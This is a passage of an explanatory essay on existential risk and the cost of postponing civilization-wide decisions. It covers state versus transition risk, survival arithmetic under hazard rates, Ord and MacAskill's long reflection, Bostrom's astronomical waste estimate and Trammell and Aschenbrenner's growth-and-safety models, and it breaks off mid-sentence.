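# The existential risk that builds up while civilization postpones its decisions

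## What it means for risk to build up while decisions wait

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe. The study of these risks is fairly young. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, the philosopher Toby Ord credited John Leslie's book *The End of the World* (1996) with the first serious attempt to fit the various extinction risks together. In 2002, Nick Bostrom widened the inquiry to cover everything that would permanently destroy humanity's potential, including a collapse of civilization with no recovery.

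Some decisions could bind every later generation, such as whether to build machines more intelligent than people, how to govern settlements on other planets, and how far to alter the human body. People have a good reason to leave these decisions for later, since their descendants may know more and judge better. But deferral, the deliberate postponement of a civilization-wide decision, keeps a choice open only if civilization survives to make it, and a civilization that is not yet safe runs some risk every year it waits.

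Extinction is the most obvious way to lose a choice, but there are others. Ord described two to Fitch: a collapse so severe that people remain foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes control of the whole world and never loses it. His book *The Precipice* (2020) treats existential catastrophes as those "from which we could never come back". A hasty decision could also produce something like the permanent regime. If one generation settles a large question badly and later generations cannot in practice change the result (writers on the subject call this lock-in), the loss may be comparable to extinction. A civilization therefore has to compare the dangers of waiting and hurrying, since both can end in an existential catastrophe.

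### State risk and transition risk

How much risk a delay adds depends on where the danger comes from. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, and it grows with the time spent there. Asteroids are the standard example. Unless someone learns to deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The danger comes from living on an undefended planet, not from any human decision, and it lasts as long as the planet is undefended.

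A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from moving to a new condition rather than from the passage of time. The usual example is the first launch of a superintelligent system, an AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) describes the probability of catastrophe as jumping during or soon after the launch and then levelling off. It levels off either because the catastrophe has happened or because a system that shares human aims is powerful enough to remove the remaining dangers.

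The second half of that description assumes that the first such system would be as powerful as McAleese supposes and that other groups could not go on to build their own. If either assumption were wrong, the launch would leave a continuing danger. McAleese allows for a similar case, in which the world could face a very high state risk if computer hardware became so cheap that anyone could build a superintelligent system on a personal computer.

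*State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the distinction between state and step risk to chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). It also notes an earlier mention by Nick Beckstead in 2013 and refers readers to chapter 7 of *The Precipice*. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that chapter sets out a long-term strategy for humanity that begins with getting out of the present danger.

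Nuclear weapons involve both kinds of risk. Inventing them was a step the world took once, in 1945, but possessing them is a state in which each further year brings another chance of war. McAleese lists nuclear war among the state risks, which is right for anyone deciding today, since the step is in the past. Someone deciding in 1940 whether to build the bomb would have had to count both the danger of the first explosion and the danger of every later year in which the weapons existed. The total danger from those later years has no obvious upper limit. Many dangerous technologies may be similar, with a step that matters mainly because it leads to a worse state.

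Whether a danger is natural or human-made is a poor guide to whether it grows with time. Nuclear war and climate change are human-made, and McAleese counts both as state risks. This is a reason to doubt the EA Forum entry's inference that most existential risk comes from moving to new conditions. The inference is based on the premises that natural risks are typically state risks, that some human-made risks are plausibly step risks, and that human-made risks make up by far the larger share of the total on Ord's estimates.

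### How the probability of survival falls

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Sandberg (2017) took the idea from survival analysis, the statistics also used to describe human mortality, and asked what a mortality table for the whole species would look like. In his simplest model, disasters strike at an average rate of λ per year. Each has a probability p of killing everyone, and if it doesn't, the population recovers fully before the next one. The hazard rate h is then p times λ. One large disaster per century, with a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone, gives a hazard rate of 0.01% a year.

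If the hazard stays constant, the probability of surviving for T years is

S(T) = exp(−hT)

where exp is the exponential function. The curve falls by the same proportion in every period of equal length. For three hazards and three waiting times, the formula gives these probabilities of survival:

| Hazard per year | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
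| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.0045% |
| 1% | 36.8% | 0.0045% | about 4 × 10⁻⁴²% |

The same figures recur along the diagonals because only the product of hazard and time matters. A civilization that cuts its hazard to a tenth can wait ten times as long for the same chance of survival. At the middle row's hazard of 0.1% a year, a person who lives for 80 years has a better than 92% chance of seeing no catastrophe, and might reasonably feel safe. But a civilization that spent 1,000 years on a decision at the same hazard would more likely than not suffer a catastrophe before it finished.

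Adding up the yearly hazards overstates the risk over long periods. A thousand years at 0.1% add up to 100%, but the probability of catastrophe is 63.2%, because each year's hazard applies only if civilization has survived until then. Sandberg points out that under a constant hazard, the expected remaining lifetime stays the same however long civilization has already survived. At 0.1% a year, it is 1,000 years at the start and still 1,000 years after ten centuries without a disaster.

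Real hazards change, and the general formula allows for that:

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The integral is the area under a graph of the hazard rate from now until time T. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses this integral and calls it "cumulative risk". The phrase more often refers to the probability that catastrophe strikes by time T, which is 1 − S(T). The two are nearly equal when they are small, but they differ more as they grow, because the area can increase without limit while the probability cannot exceed 1.

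Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that civilization has some chance of surviving indefinitely if, and only if, the total area under the hazard curve is finite. A hazard that stays above some fixed level, however low, makes catastrophe certain eventually. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, applies this kind of reasoning to thermonuclear war. He likens it to asteroids and hundred-year floods, and argues that it is inevitable in the long run if governments do nothing. Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, considered a case in which the risk keeps falling. In a passage quoted in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?*, he supposed that the probability of nuclear war is 1% this year and that each year people bring it down to 80% of what it was the year before. The yearly figures then add up to only 5% for all time. The two claims are compatible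 because Rendall's is about a world that neglects the danger, while Garwin's figure depends entirely on the reductions continuing.

Eventual catastrophe can be certain even if the hazard keeps falling. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year and falls to 1%/(1 + t) after t years. The area under that curve grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain eventually, but the area grows so slowly that the probability of surviving 10,000 years is still about 91%. For a civilization deciding whether to wait for a fixed period, the area under the curve over that period matters more than its limit.

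A constant hazard seems to be a fair first approximation for natural species. Sandberg reviewed the fossil evidence and concluded that species survival is roughly exponential, although in one study of foraminifera (single-celled marine organisms) the probability of extinction rose from 0.08 per million years for young species to 0.17 for species 40 million years old. There is less reason to expect a constant rate for humanity, because a growing population makes it harder for a single disaster to kill everyone, while new weapons make it easier. Sandberg did not think anyone knew enough to draw up a sensible mortality table for humanity.

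When the yearly hazard is uncertain, compounding a best guess over many centuries makes a long wait look more hopeless than the evidence warrants. Suppose that someone considers a hazard of 0.01% a year and one of 0.19% equally likely. The average hazard is 0.1%, for which the table gives a 36.8% chance of survival after 1,000 years. The correct figure is the average of the two survival probabilities, which is 52.7%. After 10,000 years it is 18.4%, compared with 0.0045% in the table, and nearly all of that remaining chance comes from the possibility that the hazard was low all along.

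### Hurrying and preparing

State risk is a reason to hurry towards safety. Suppose a measure would reduce a hazard from 0.1% a year to 0.01%. If people adopt it after 100 years, the probability of surviving 1,000 years is 82.7%. If they adopt it after 500 years, the probability is 57.7%. Sandberg illustrates the general point with a graph of survival probability on a logarithmic scale, where a constant hazard is a straight downward line. Flattening the slope early leaves the line higher at every later date than flattening it by the same amount later.

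On the same graph, a transition risk is a sudden vertical drop, and its date may not matter. If a step carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and leaves the later hazard unchanged, it multiplies the probability of survival by 0.9 whether it comes in year 10 or year 500. Sandberg infers that humanity may want to put such steps off indefinitely. Delay reduces a transition risk only if people use the time to learn how to take the step more safely. Delay can also make matters worse, and Sandberg mentions two possible reasons, the order in which technologies arrive and a hardware overhang, which is a stock of cheap computing power that builds up before anyone knows how to use it for advanced AI.

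The hard cases are steps that would themselves reduce the state risk. Suppose again that the background hazard is 0.1% a year, and that a step with a 10% chance of catastrophe would, if it succeeded, bring the hazard to zero. Taking it in year 10 gives an 89.1% chance of long-run survival. Waiting until year 50 raises that to 93.2% if the time is used to lower the step's risk from 10% to 2%. Waiting until year 500 gives only 60.7%, even if the step is perfectly safe by then. Whether to wait depends on how fast preparation makes the step safer and how fast other dangers accumulate in the meantime. McAleese frames the choice about superintelligent AI this way, and adds that the other dangers include further steps, such as new biological technologies, as well as state risks.

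People who agree on all of this can still give opposite advice, because they disagree about which kind of risk is larger. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide to part of Bostrom's chapter 14 for an online reading group, reports that Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself, which favours patience. The guide also records an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect roughly 10²² stars but have found no sign of a civilization that has spread among them, so there must be an obstacle between the birth of a star and the settlement of space that almost nothing gets past, called the Great Filter. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it is unlikely to be a runaway AI, since an AI that spread through space would be as visible as a civilization that did. The danger would then more probably lie in the period before such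 AI, and the state risks that Bostrom thought low, or some unknown danger, would deserve more weight.

The objection depends on the obstacle being ahead of us. It could be behind us, because for all anyone knows, life hardly ever begins. One participant in the reading group also replied that an AI could destroy a civilization without leaving its planet. The objection seems to justify less confidence in Bostrom's ranking, but it is far from enough to reverse it.

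### Three meanings of delay

Arguments about waiting often go wrong because "delay" can mean postponing one decision, halting technology, or postponing all irreversible change, and these affect survival quite differently.

Postponing one decision delays a particular step while everything else continues. Governments might agree, for instance, not to launch a superintelligent system for twenty years. A background hazard of 0.1% a year would lower the probability of survival by about 2% over that time. Other technologies, including dangerous ones, would also continue to develop, so McAleese considers slowing the risky technologies together while speeding up the protective ones, a policy Bostrom calls differential technological development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly study technology as a whole, but they accept that a selective policy may work better. For example, encouraging vaccines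 and discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well lower the risk from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

In the simplest of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, so permanently halting technology fixes the hazard rate at its present level and makes catastrophe certain in the end. This conclusion assumes that all of the danger is state risk. If the danger came instead from a series of risky experiments, each with its own chance of disaster, slowing them down would not change the total risk, but stopping them would prevent the disasters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that stagnation can lower the risk in such a world. A halt therefore avoids the dangers of new steps but leaves people exposed to the dangers that already exist.

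A civilization could postpone all irreversible change without slowing its research. People could keep curing diseases and learning to deflect asteroids, so the hazard could keep falling, while they put off any decision their descendants would be unable to undo. Ord's examples of such decisions, in the conversation with Fitch, include how to govern a growing number of planets and whether all humans should continue to share certain qualities. The boundary is difficult to draw because a new technology often can't be withdrawn once many people know how to make it. A civilization that treated every such invention as irreversible would halt a large part of technology.

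An objection to one of these policies may not apply to another. Permanent stagnation is certain to end in catastrophe eventually, but that is no reason to reject a twenty-year wait before a single launch. And although waiting those twenty years would do little harm, it doesn't follow that every lasting decision can safely be left open for ten thousand years.

### The main positions

Writers who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what a civilization in danger should do. Ord thinks humanity should first make itself safe and only then take its time deciding what is valuable, in a period he calls the long reflection. Others want to pass through the dangerous period quickly, or to hold back from a particular dangerous step until it is safer. On another view, which considers only the interests of people alive today, the wait should be short. Some critics doubt that the risk will ever fall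 far enough to make a very long future likely. Others doubt that humanity can secure its safety first and leave later decisions open, because the arrangements that keep it safe may already settle much of what was to be decided.

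## The case for securing safety first and reflecting afterwards

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a three-stage strategy for humanity. People would first reach existential security, meaning that existential risk is low and stays low. They would then hold a long reflection on what kind of future would be best. Finally, they would work to achieve humanity's potential, for example by settling other star systems. The order matters because spending ten thousand years on moral philosophy would be unsafe for a civilization in danger, though perhaps not for a secure one. Ord told Fitch that a secure civilization would have no need to rush into the first future that came along.

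### What existential security would consist of

Reaching security involves getting through the dangers already present and setting up lasting safeguards against dangers that may not exist yet. People can work on both tasks at the same time. *What is existential security* quotes Ord, who compares the present dangers to the latest fire, and the safeguards to changes that would stop fire from ever being a serious threat again. He thinks it would be enough to handle each new risk properly from the start or avoid it altogether, which doesn't require foreseeing every risk now.

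Many of the safeguards would be norms and institutions that make people more prudent and patient. Ord told Fitch that he could not yet say which institutional changes would help most. One of his suggestions is to give future generations official representatives, perhaps with seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords, and to hold them accountable. He also thinks that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century.

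Such measures would be a modest start on a system that has to work for thousands of years. They would also have to work without trial and error, since nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe. Ord accepts that institutions determined never to fail might overreach and so diminish humanity's potential in a different way.

Existential security doesn't require zero risk. Ord thinks of a risk budget for the whole future, which each generation should use sparingly. If the risk stayed at 1% a century, civilization would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time humanity has already survived. If the risk instead began at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be better than 90%. Ord argues that such a decline may be easier than it sounds, because knowledge and institutions built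 in one century go on reducing risk in later ones, and because the supply of dangerous new technologies may eventually run out.

Both reasons seem plausible, but the decline has to continue for a very long time. After 10,000 years on this path, the risk from all causes, including natural disasters, would have to be about 1 in 4 million a century. *What is existential security* mentions an alternative, a risk so low that it never needs to fall further. At 1 in 100 trillion a year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1%. Some critics doubt that risk can fall so low, and EA Forum's *Long reflection* cites others who doubt that getting there would leave much to reflect on.

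### What the long reflection would be for

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who has promoted the long reflection alongside Ord, starts from the likelihood of moral error. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects several of his statements. In one, he points out that Aristotle devoted himself to ethics and still defended slavery, because he thought some people couldn't live well without it. MacAskill infers that people today are probably making equally serious mistakes. If they settled the galaxy now, they might spread those mistakes too far for anyone who later recognized them to correct.

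He therefore wants extinction risk "reduced to basically zero", and then perhaps ten billion people to spend 10,000 years working out what is of value. He compares this to the time a person should spend thinking before choosing a career. If civilization lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of its existence as seven hours is of an 80-year life. That seems a short time for such a large decision, but the comparison assumes that civilization will survive those 10,000 years.

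During this period people would commit to as little as possible. MacAskill favours changes that almost any moral view would welcome, such as a better understanding of the world and a greater ability to empathize. AI systems could supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, but he would leave the judgments to people, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless to tell very capable machines to find out what is right and then do it. If people never agreed, they might compromise by devoting different parts of the universe to different ideals.

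Ord's version is more relaxed. He described to Fitch a public conversation that people could join if they wished, while others got on with their own projects. Its subjects would include whether separate civilizations need some kind of constitution to stop them from destroying each other. He said the period "could last for centuries". The research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute suggests "perhaps tens of thousands of years", and MacAskill spoke in one interview of "a million years or something".

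These figures seem to be illustrations, since none comes with an estimate of how long the questions would take to answer. They range from a few centuries to a million years, a factor of several thousand, and the yearly risk that civilization could tolerate while it reflects varies by the same factor.

The reflection might also be much shorter than 1,000 years. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay supporting the idea, accepts that nobody could freeze progress for that long while people thought, and reports that Ord never meant the proposal to be so exact. It argues that once AI can do intellectual work, a few years of reflection with its help might achieve more than 1,000 years of unaided human thought.

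One reader replied that the AI systems now under development won't be capable of the full range of human reasoning, so the work would still go at human speed. The reader also objected that a long chain of argument is likely to go wrong somewhere if nobody tests it against experience. The first objection may not last, given how quickly AI is improving, but the second applies to any reasoner. If people are to make the final judgments, they will also need time to take in the arguments and change their minds. Faster machines could produce and check arguments more quickly, but it's less clear that they would shorten that time.

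In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill now presents the long reflection as one of several proposals for what he calls viatopia. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* explains viatopia as a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks such a state would plausibly have very low existential risk and room for many moral views. Safety is still part of the plan, but a society could reach viatopia without setting aside a separate period for reflection.

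Safety alone wouldn't ensure that anyone reflected. Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA quotes, objects to the argument that humanity should just survive and leave the moral questions to its wiser descendants. He argues that if careful and modest people are in charge of the future, most of the bad outcomes have already been avoided, and that the greater danger is that things go wrong before such people have any control. Gloor is writing mainly about views that give priority to preventing suffering, but his point matters to anyone who expects reflection to follow security, because the benefit of that reflection has to be multiplied by the probability that it takes place.

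### What a year of delay costs

A civilization that delays settling space while it thinks loses potential lives, and Bostrom (2003) estimated how many in *Astronomical Waste*. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, the resources of one star might support 10⁴² computing operations a second, and a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ a second or fewer. If computers can simulate human minds, the supercluster could then support about 10³⁸ lives at once. Each century of delay loses about that many potential lives, or some 10²⁹ a second.

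Bostrom also made a more cautious estimate that excluded simulated minds and assumed 10 billion biological people around an average star. The loss was still more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these figures seem to justify the greatest possible haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically affect would last years or decades. Such a delay would therefore waste a tiny share of the future, while an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, presumably on the reasoning that 10 million years is 1% of a billion.

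The calculation assumes that the lives would be worth living, that their value can be added together, and that a life counts for as much in the distant future as it does now. Bostrom thought the conclusion would still hold if the last two assumptions were relaxed somewhat, but he thought speed matters more to someone whose concern is for existing people.

Ord (2021) measures the loss differently in *The Edges of Our Universe*. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away, and every year some of them pass beyond the reach of anything that could leave Earth, even light. According to Ord, the region still within reach has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius is shrinking by about one light year a year. A sphere's volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast as its radius, so the yearly loss is about 3 parts in 16.5 billion,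 or one in 5.5 billion, which is close to Ord's round figure of one in 5 billion.

The expansion of the universe puts about three galaxies a year out of our reach, but it would take 50 million years to lose 1% of the reachable volume and about a billion years to lose 20%. Ord found that these proportions are much the same for spacecraft travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster. They depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion keeps accelerating, and he warns that this isn't settled science. In *The Precipice*, he used the same estimate to reject "a grand strategy of haste". Bostrom's figures imply a yearly loss of at most one part in a billion, so the two estimates roughly agree.

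At an existential risk of 0.1% a year, the expected yearly loss is about 5 million times larger than Ord's estimate of the yearly loss from cosmic expansion. The harm from delay therefore comes mainly from the risk that people bear while they wait, and the lost galaxies add very little to it.

Bostrom's estimate that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years counts only the cost of lost time, not the risk of catastrophe during the delay. If that background risk were 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting would add about one percentage point of risk, which would cancel the benefit of making a dangerous step one percentage point safer. A delay of 10 million years would be worthwhile only if the wait were almost free of danger.

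Bostrom's argument also supports becoming safe better than it supports reflecting afterwards. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, object that it implicitly treats most possible futures as either nearly worthless or nearly the best. If many futures lie in between, they argue, people can also do a great deal of good by influencing which values and institutions become locked in, and who holds power. This is a reason not to make reducing existential risk the overwhelming priority, but it supports reflection, which would have little point if every civilization that survived did about equally well.

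### How low the hazard has to be

Cumulative risk is the obvious objection to a reflection that lasts for thousands of years. The answer is that the reflection begins only when the yearly risk is already very low, and waiting is then cheap. Simple arithmetic shows how low it has to be. If people will accept a probability r of catastrophe over T years, a constant hazard h can be no higher than

h = −ln(1 − r) / T

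where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 10% risk, this is about 0.105 divided by the number of years. The table applies the formula to several lengths of reflection, and adds the share of the reachable universe that would be lost at Ord's rate.

| Length of reflection | Reachable universe lost | Highest yearly hazard for a 10% risk | Highest yearly hazard for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.0000002% | 1 in 95 | 1 in 995 |
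| 500 years | 0.00001% | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 995,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 99.5 million |

Ord calls an existential risk of 1% a century, or about 1 in 10,000 a year, an excellent start. At that rate, the total risk over 1,000 years would stay within the 10% limit, but civilization would probably not survive 10,000 years of reflection. The same level of security could therefore be enough for the centuries Ord mentioned to Fitch but far too little for MacAskill's 10,000 years, let alone his million.

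The length of the reflection matters much less if the risk per century falls over time. If the risk starts at 1% a century and falls by a tenth every century, as in Ord's example, the total risk is about 6% over the first 1,000 years and less than 10% over all time. A million-year reflection would then be only about three percentage points riskier than a thousand-year one.

A 10% limit on risk is arbitrary. A reflection that carries a 10% risk is worth holding if it raises the expected value of the future by more than about 11%, assuming there would otherwise be no risk. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that the gain could be much larger, because acting on the wrong moral theory might lose most of the achievable value. It gives the example of a huge population of barely happy minds, which might be an excellent outcome on one theory of population ethics but would be terrible on another that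 counts lives below a certain level of welfare against the total. If reflection could double the expected value of the future, even a 50% risk would break even.

But the benefit of more reflection probably diminishes. If most of it comes in the first 1,000 years, the remaining benefit has to justify a further 9% risk over the other 9,000, at an annual hazard of 1 in 95,000. A sensible society would decide when to stop by comparing what it was likely to learn from another century of reflection with the danger of that century.

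The table may also overstate the risk that reflection adds, because people would face some danger even if they didn't reflect. Ord observes that independent settlements around many stars would make a civilization much more robust to disasters, so holding back from space might mean giving up some protection. But he also expects that wars and ideological conflicts could spread between distant settlements as long as they could still reach one another. It's hard to say whether settling space quickly would make civilization safer overall.

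A harder problem is knowing whether the hazard is low enough. At 1 in 95,000 a year, a civilization has a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 years unharmed. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is still about 90%. A thousand quiet years would therefore reveal little about which of the two hazards people were facing, although the difference would matter greatly to a 10,000-year plan. Ord told Fitch that people can't run repeated trials of existential risks, so they have to rely on the best available evidence and some inductive reasoning. The case for a long wait would then rest on an analysis of each possible danger, including dangers that nobody has thought of.

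The chance of a mistake in that analysis can easily be the largest part of the risk. Suppose people are 90% sure that the hazard is 1 in a million a year, but see a 10% chance that they have overlooked something and the hazard is 1 in 1,000 a year. The probability of catastrophe during a 10,000-year reflection is then about 11%, and ten of those eleven percentage points come from the possibility that they are wrong. They could stop the reflection early if they discovered the mistake, but they might not discover it before a catastrophe happened.

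### The time it takes to become safe

The answer to the cumulative-risk objection applies only once civilization is secure. In *The Precipice*, Ord calls the present situation "unsustainable" and expects humanity to either secure its future or fail to do so over the next few centuries. People would face today's level of risk, or something like it, for at least part of that time. At 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk would reach 10% in 105 years, the same as over a 10,000-year reflection with an annual risk of 1 in 95,000.

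If reaching security took 300 years, with a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year, the chance of getting there would be 74%. The 10,000-year reflection would then lower the overall chance of survival to 67%. Reaching security in 150 years instead would raise it to 77%, even with the full reflection. On these assumptions, reaching security 150 years sooner would improve the chance of survival more than skipping the reflection, even if skipping it removed all later risk.

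## The case for passing through the dangerous period quickly

If most of the risk comes before civilization is secure, reaching security sooner should reduce the total risk. Some writers apply this reasoning to technology as a whole. They accept that inventions such as nuclear weapons have probably made the world more dangerous, but they expect further progress, and the wealth it brings, to make it safe again. As Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Risks of Stagnation*, "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

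Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the full argument in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Aschenbrenner wrote the first version alone, and the two rebuilt it in 2024 around three models. They start with danger that depends only on the level of technology, then allow society to pay for safety, and finally consider danger that comes from developing something new. They set aside natural disasters, citing an estimated risk of less than 1 in 870,000 a year, so "survival" means never suffering a human-made catastrophe.

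### Danger that depends only on technology

In the simplest model, the hazard rate h depends only on A, a number representing the general level of technology. Advanced technology includes both dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, and protective ones, such as making vaccines, so h may rise or fall as A increases. But h is always above zero, and A grows without limit.

To find the total hazard X, the area under the hazard curve, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the hazard over levels of technology instead of over time. If technology advances at a speed of Ȧ units a year, civilization spends 1/Ȧ years on each unit, so the area is

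X = ∫ h(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

with A running from its present level to infinity. Each level contributes its hazard multiplied by the time civilization spends there. Going faster reduces the time and leaves the hazard at each level unchanged, so the total falls.

Suppose that the next stage of technology has a hazard of 0.2% a year and takes a century to cross at the usual speed, and that the hazard afterwards is practically zero. The total hazard is 0.2, which gives an 82% chance of survival. At twice the speed the chance is 90%, and at half the speed it is 67%. If the hazard was 0.1% a year before this stage, hurrying would make it double sooner, so people living through the faster version might think hurrying was a mistake. They would be right that their own decade had become more dangerous, but civilization would have had to cross the same stage anyway.

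This argument holds only if technology stays ahead of its old path. If a burst of progress leads to a slowdown that returns technology to that path after a few years, civilization may reach a dangerous level early and stay there longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that such a burst could either raise or lower existential risk.

If the total hazard over all time is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration makes no difference because it removes only a finite part of that total. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make the total finite. Suppose the hazard is 1% divided by the level of technology. If technology grows in proportion to 1 + t, the hazard falls as 1%/(1 + t), which is too slow to keep the total finite. If technology grows as (1 + t)² instead, the total hazard is only 0.01, and the chance of survival is 99%.

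Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain, because it holds the hazard above zero forever. Even a return to a safer past would not help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924, when the hazard may have been much lower than it is today. The survivors would largely have to repeat the past century's nuclear standoffs, polluting industries and biological dangers, and if this happened often enough, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

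That catastrophe might not happen for a long time, which matters if the period ahead is very dangerous. A contributor to *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion, suggested that the argument might fail if the hazard is low today but has a very high peak ahead, perhaps because of advanced AI. Suppose crossing the peak carries a 90% chance of catastrophe and leads to permanent safety, while today's hazard is 0.01% a year. Staying put gives a 90% chance of surviving the next 1,000 years, compared with 10% for going ahead. Over 100,000 years, the chance of survival falls to 1 in 22,000 for staying put but remains 10% for going ahead. The choice depends on how much weight people give to the distant future and on whether they could use some of the time before the crossing to make it safer.

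### Why a richer society may become safer

Nothing in the simplest model gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, speeding it up in the hope that the trend will reverse looks like a gamble. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner, who chooses what fraction x of possible consumption people actually enjoy. People give up the rest for safety, either by paying for measures such as pandemic detection or by banning dangerous methods of production. The hazard is now

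h = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant, α measures how strongly technology increases the danger, and β how strongly sacrifices reduce it. New technology always makes things worse if x stays the same. But β is larger than α, so society can lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all its additional wealth into safety. Without that condition, civilization could survive only if consumption fell towards zero.

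While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly, and the future they might lose is worth less than it will be later. The planner therefore accepts each new technology as it comes, and the hazard rises. As people become richer, giving up a little consumption hurts less and survival becomes more valuable. Eventually the planner starts sacrificing consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as an economy grows and then falls.

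Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls by half if γ is 1, and by nearly two thirds if γ is 1.5. Under the best policy, the benefit of consuming 1% more equals the harm from the extra danger, and that harm is proportional to the hazard multiplied by the value of civilization's future.

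If γ is above 1, the benefit of consuming 1% more shrinks towards zero, while the value of the future approaches a ceiling. The hazard has to shrink as well to keep the balance, and the total hazard is finite. If γ is below 1, the benefit and the value of the future grow at the same rate, so the hazard settles at a constant level and catastrophe is certain. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to stop catastrophe from being certain. Civilization therefore has a chance of lasting only if rich people care so little about becoming richer that they would rather buy safety. Economists usually estimate γ at more than 1, but their estimates come from people at ordinary incomes, and the result depends on γ also being above 1 for people who are enormously richer.

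To illustrate the curve, Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world in which technology grows by 2% a year and γ is 1.5. Their year 0 is 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so year 75 is 2024. They chose the parameters so that the hazard is about 0.1% in year 75, matching a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change, and starts falling around year 100. The probability of surviving from year 75 onwards is then about 65%. This figure is an illustration of the model, not a forecast, because the present hazard and the date of the peak are both assumptions.

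Even with the best possible policy, the hazard in this simulation declines slowly. In the long run it falls by 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve, and more than nine tenths of the total hazard comes after the peak. To keep the risk over a 10,000-year reflection to 10%, the hazard could be at most 1 in 95,000 a year, a level it would not reach until roughly 1,200 years after the peak. Society would also be giving up an ever larger share of what it could consume, because possible consumption grows by 2% a year and actual consumption by only 0.8%.

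Trammell and Aschenbrenner then ask what would happen if all technology suddenly leapt forward by ten years. Civilization would avoid the next decade's hazard, which is an area under the hazard curve of 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1), or about 0.011. Its chance of survival would increase by a factor of about 1.011, a small gain of roughly 0.7 percentage points over the original 65%.

A lasting change in the growth rate would matter much more. If technology permanently grew twice as fast, civilization would spend half as long at each level of technology. The planner would also be more careful there, because a faster-growing civilization has a more valuable future to lose. The total hazard would fall by at least half, and the chance of survival would rise to about 81% or more. Growing at half the speed would lower that chance to 42% or less.

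Even if technology never stops growing, it can grow too slowly for civilization to survive. With the simulation's parameters, catastrophe is certain if technology grows only in proportion to the fourth power of time. Catastrophe is also certain if technology approaches a ceiling, because the hazard then stops falling while it is still above zero. Survival in the model therefore requires technology to keep growing without limit, which is a strong assumption.

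An earlier version of this model linked danger to consumption. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the most worrying dangers plausibly come from technology, according to a forum *Summary* of his paper. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their revised model, in which technology itself raises the hazard, avoids the objection.

### When development itself is the danger

A world of state risk naturally favours speed. To allow for transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on how fast technology is advancing:

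h = c × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β

The new parameter, ζ (zeta), measures how strongly the hazard responds to speed. If running two experiments at once is exactly as dangerous as running them one after the other, ζ is 1, as in the economist Charles Jones's models. If policy stays fixed, doubling the speed multiplies the total risk of a stretch of development by 2^(ζ−1). The risk halves if ζ is 0, stays the same if ζ is 1 and doubles if ζ is 2. A value above 1 would make sense if rushing makes people careless, or if they need the results of one experiment to make the next one safe.

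A planner who responds well can make speed safer than this. Faster development is a reason for stricter precautions, and one precaution may cover many experiments. Testing sewage for new pathogens, for example, reduces the danger from every laboratory at work. Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as

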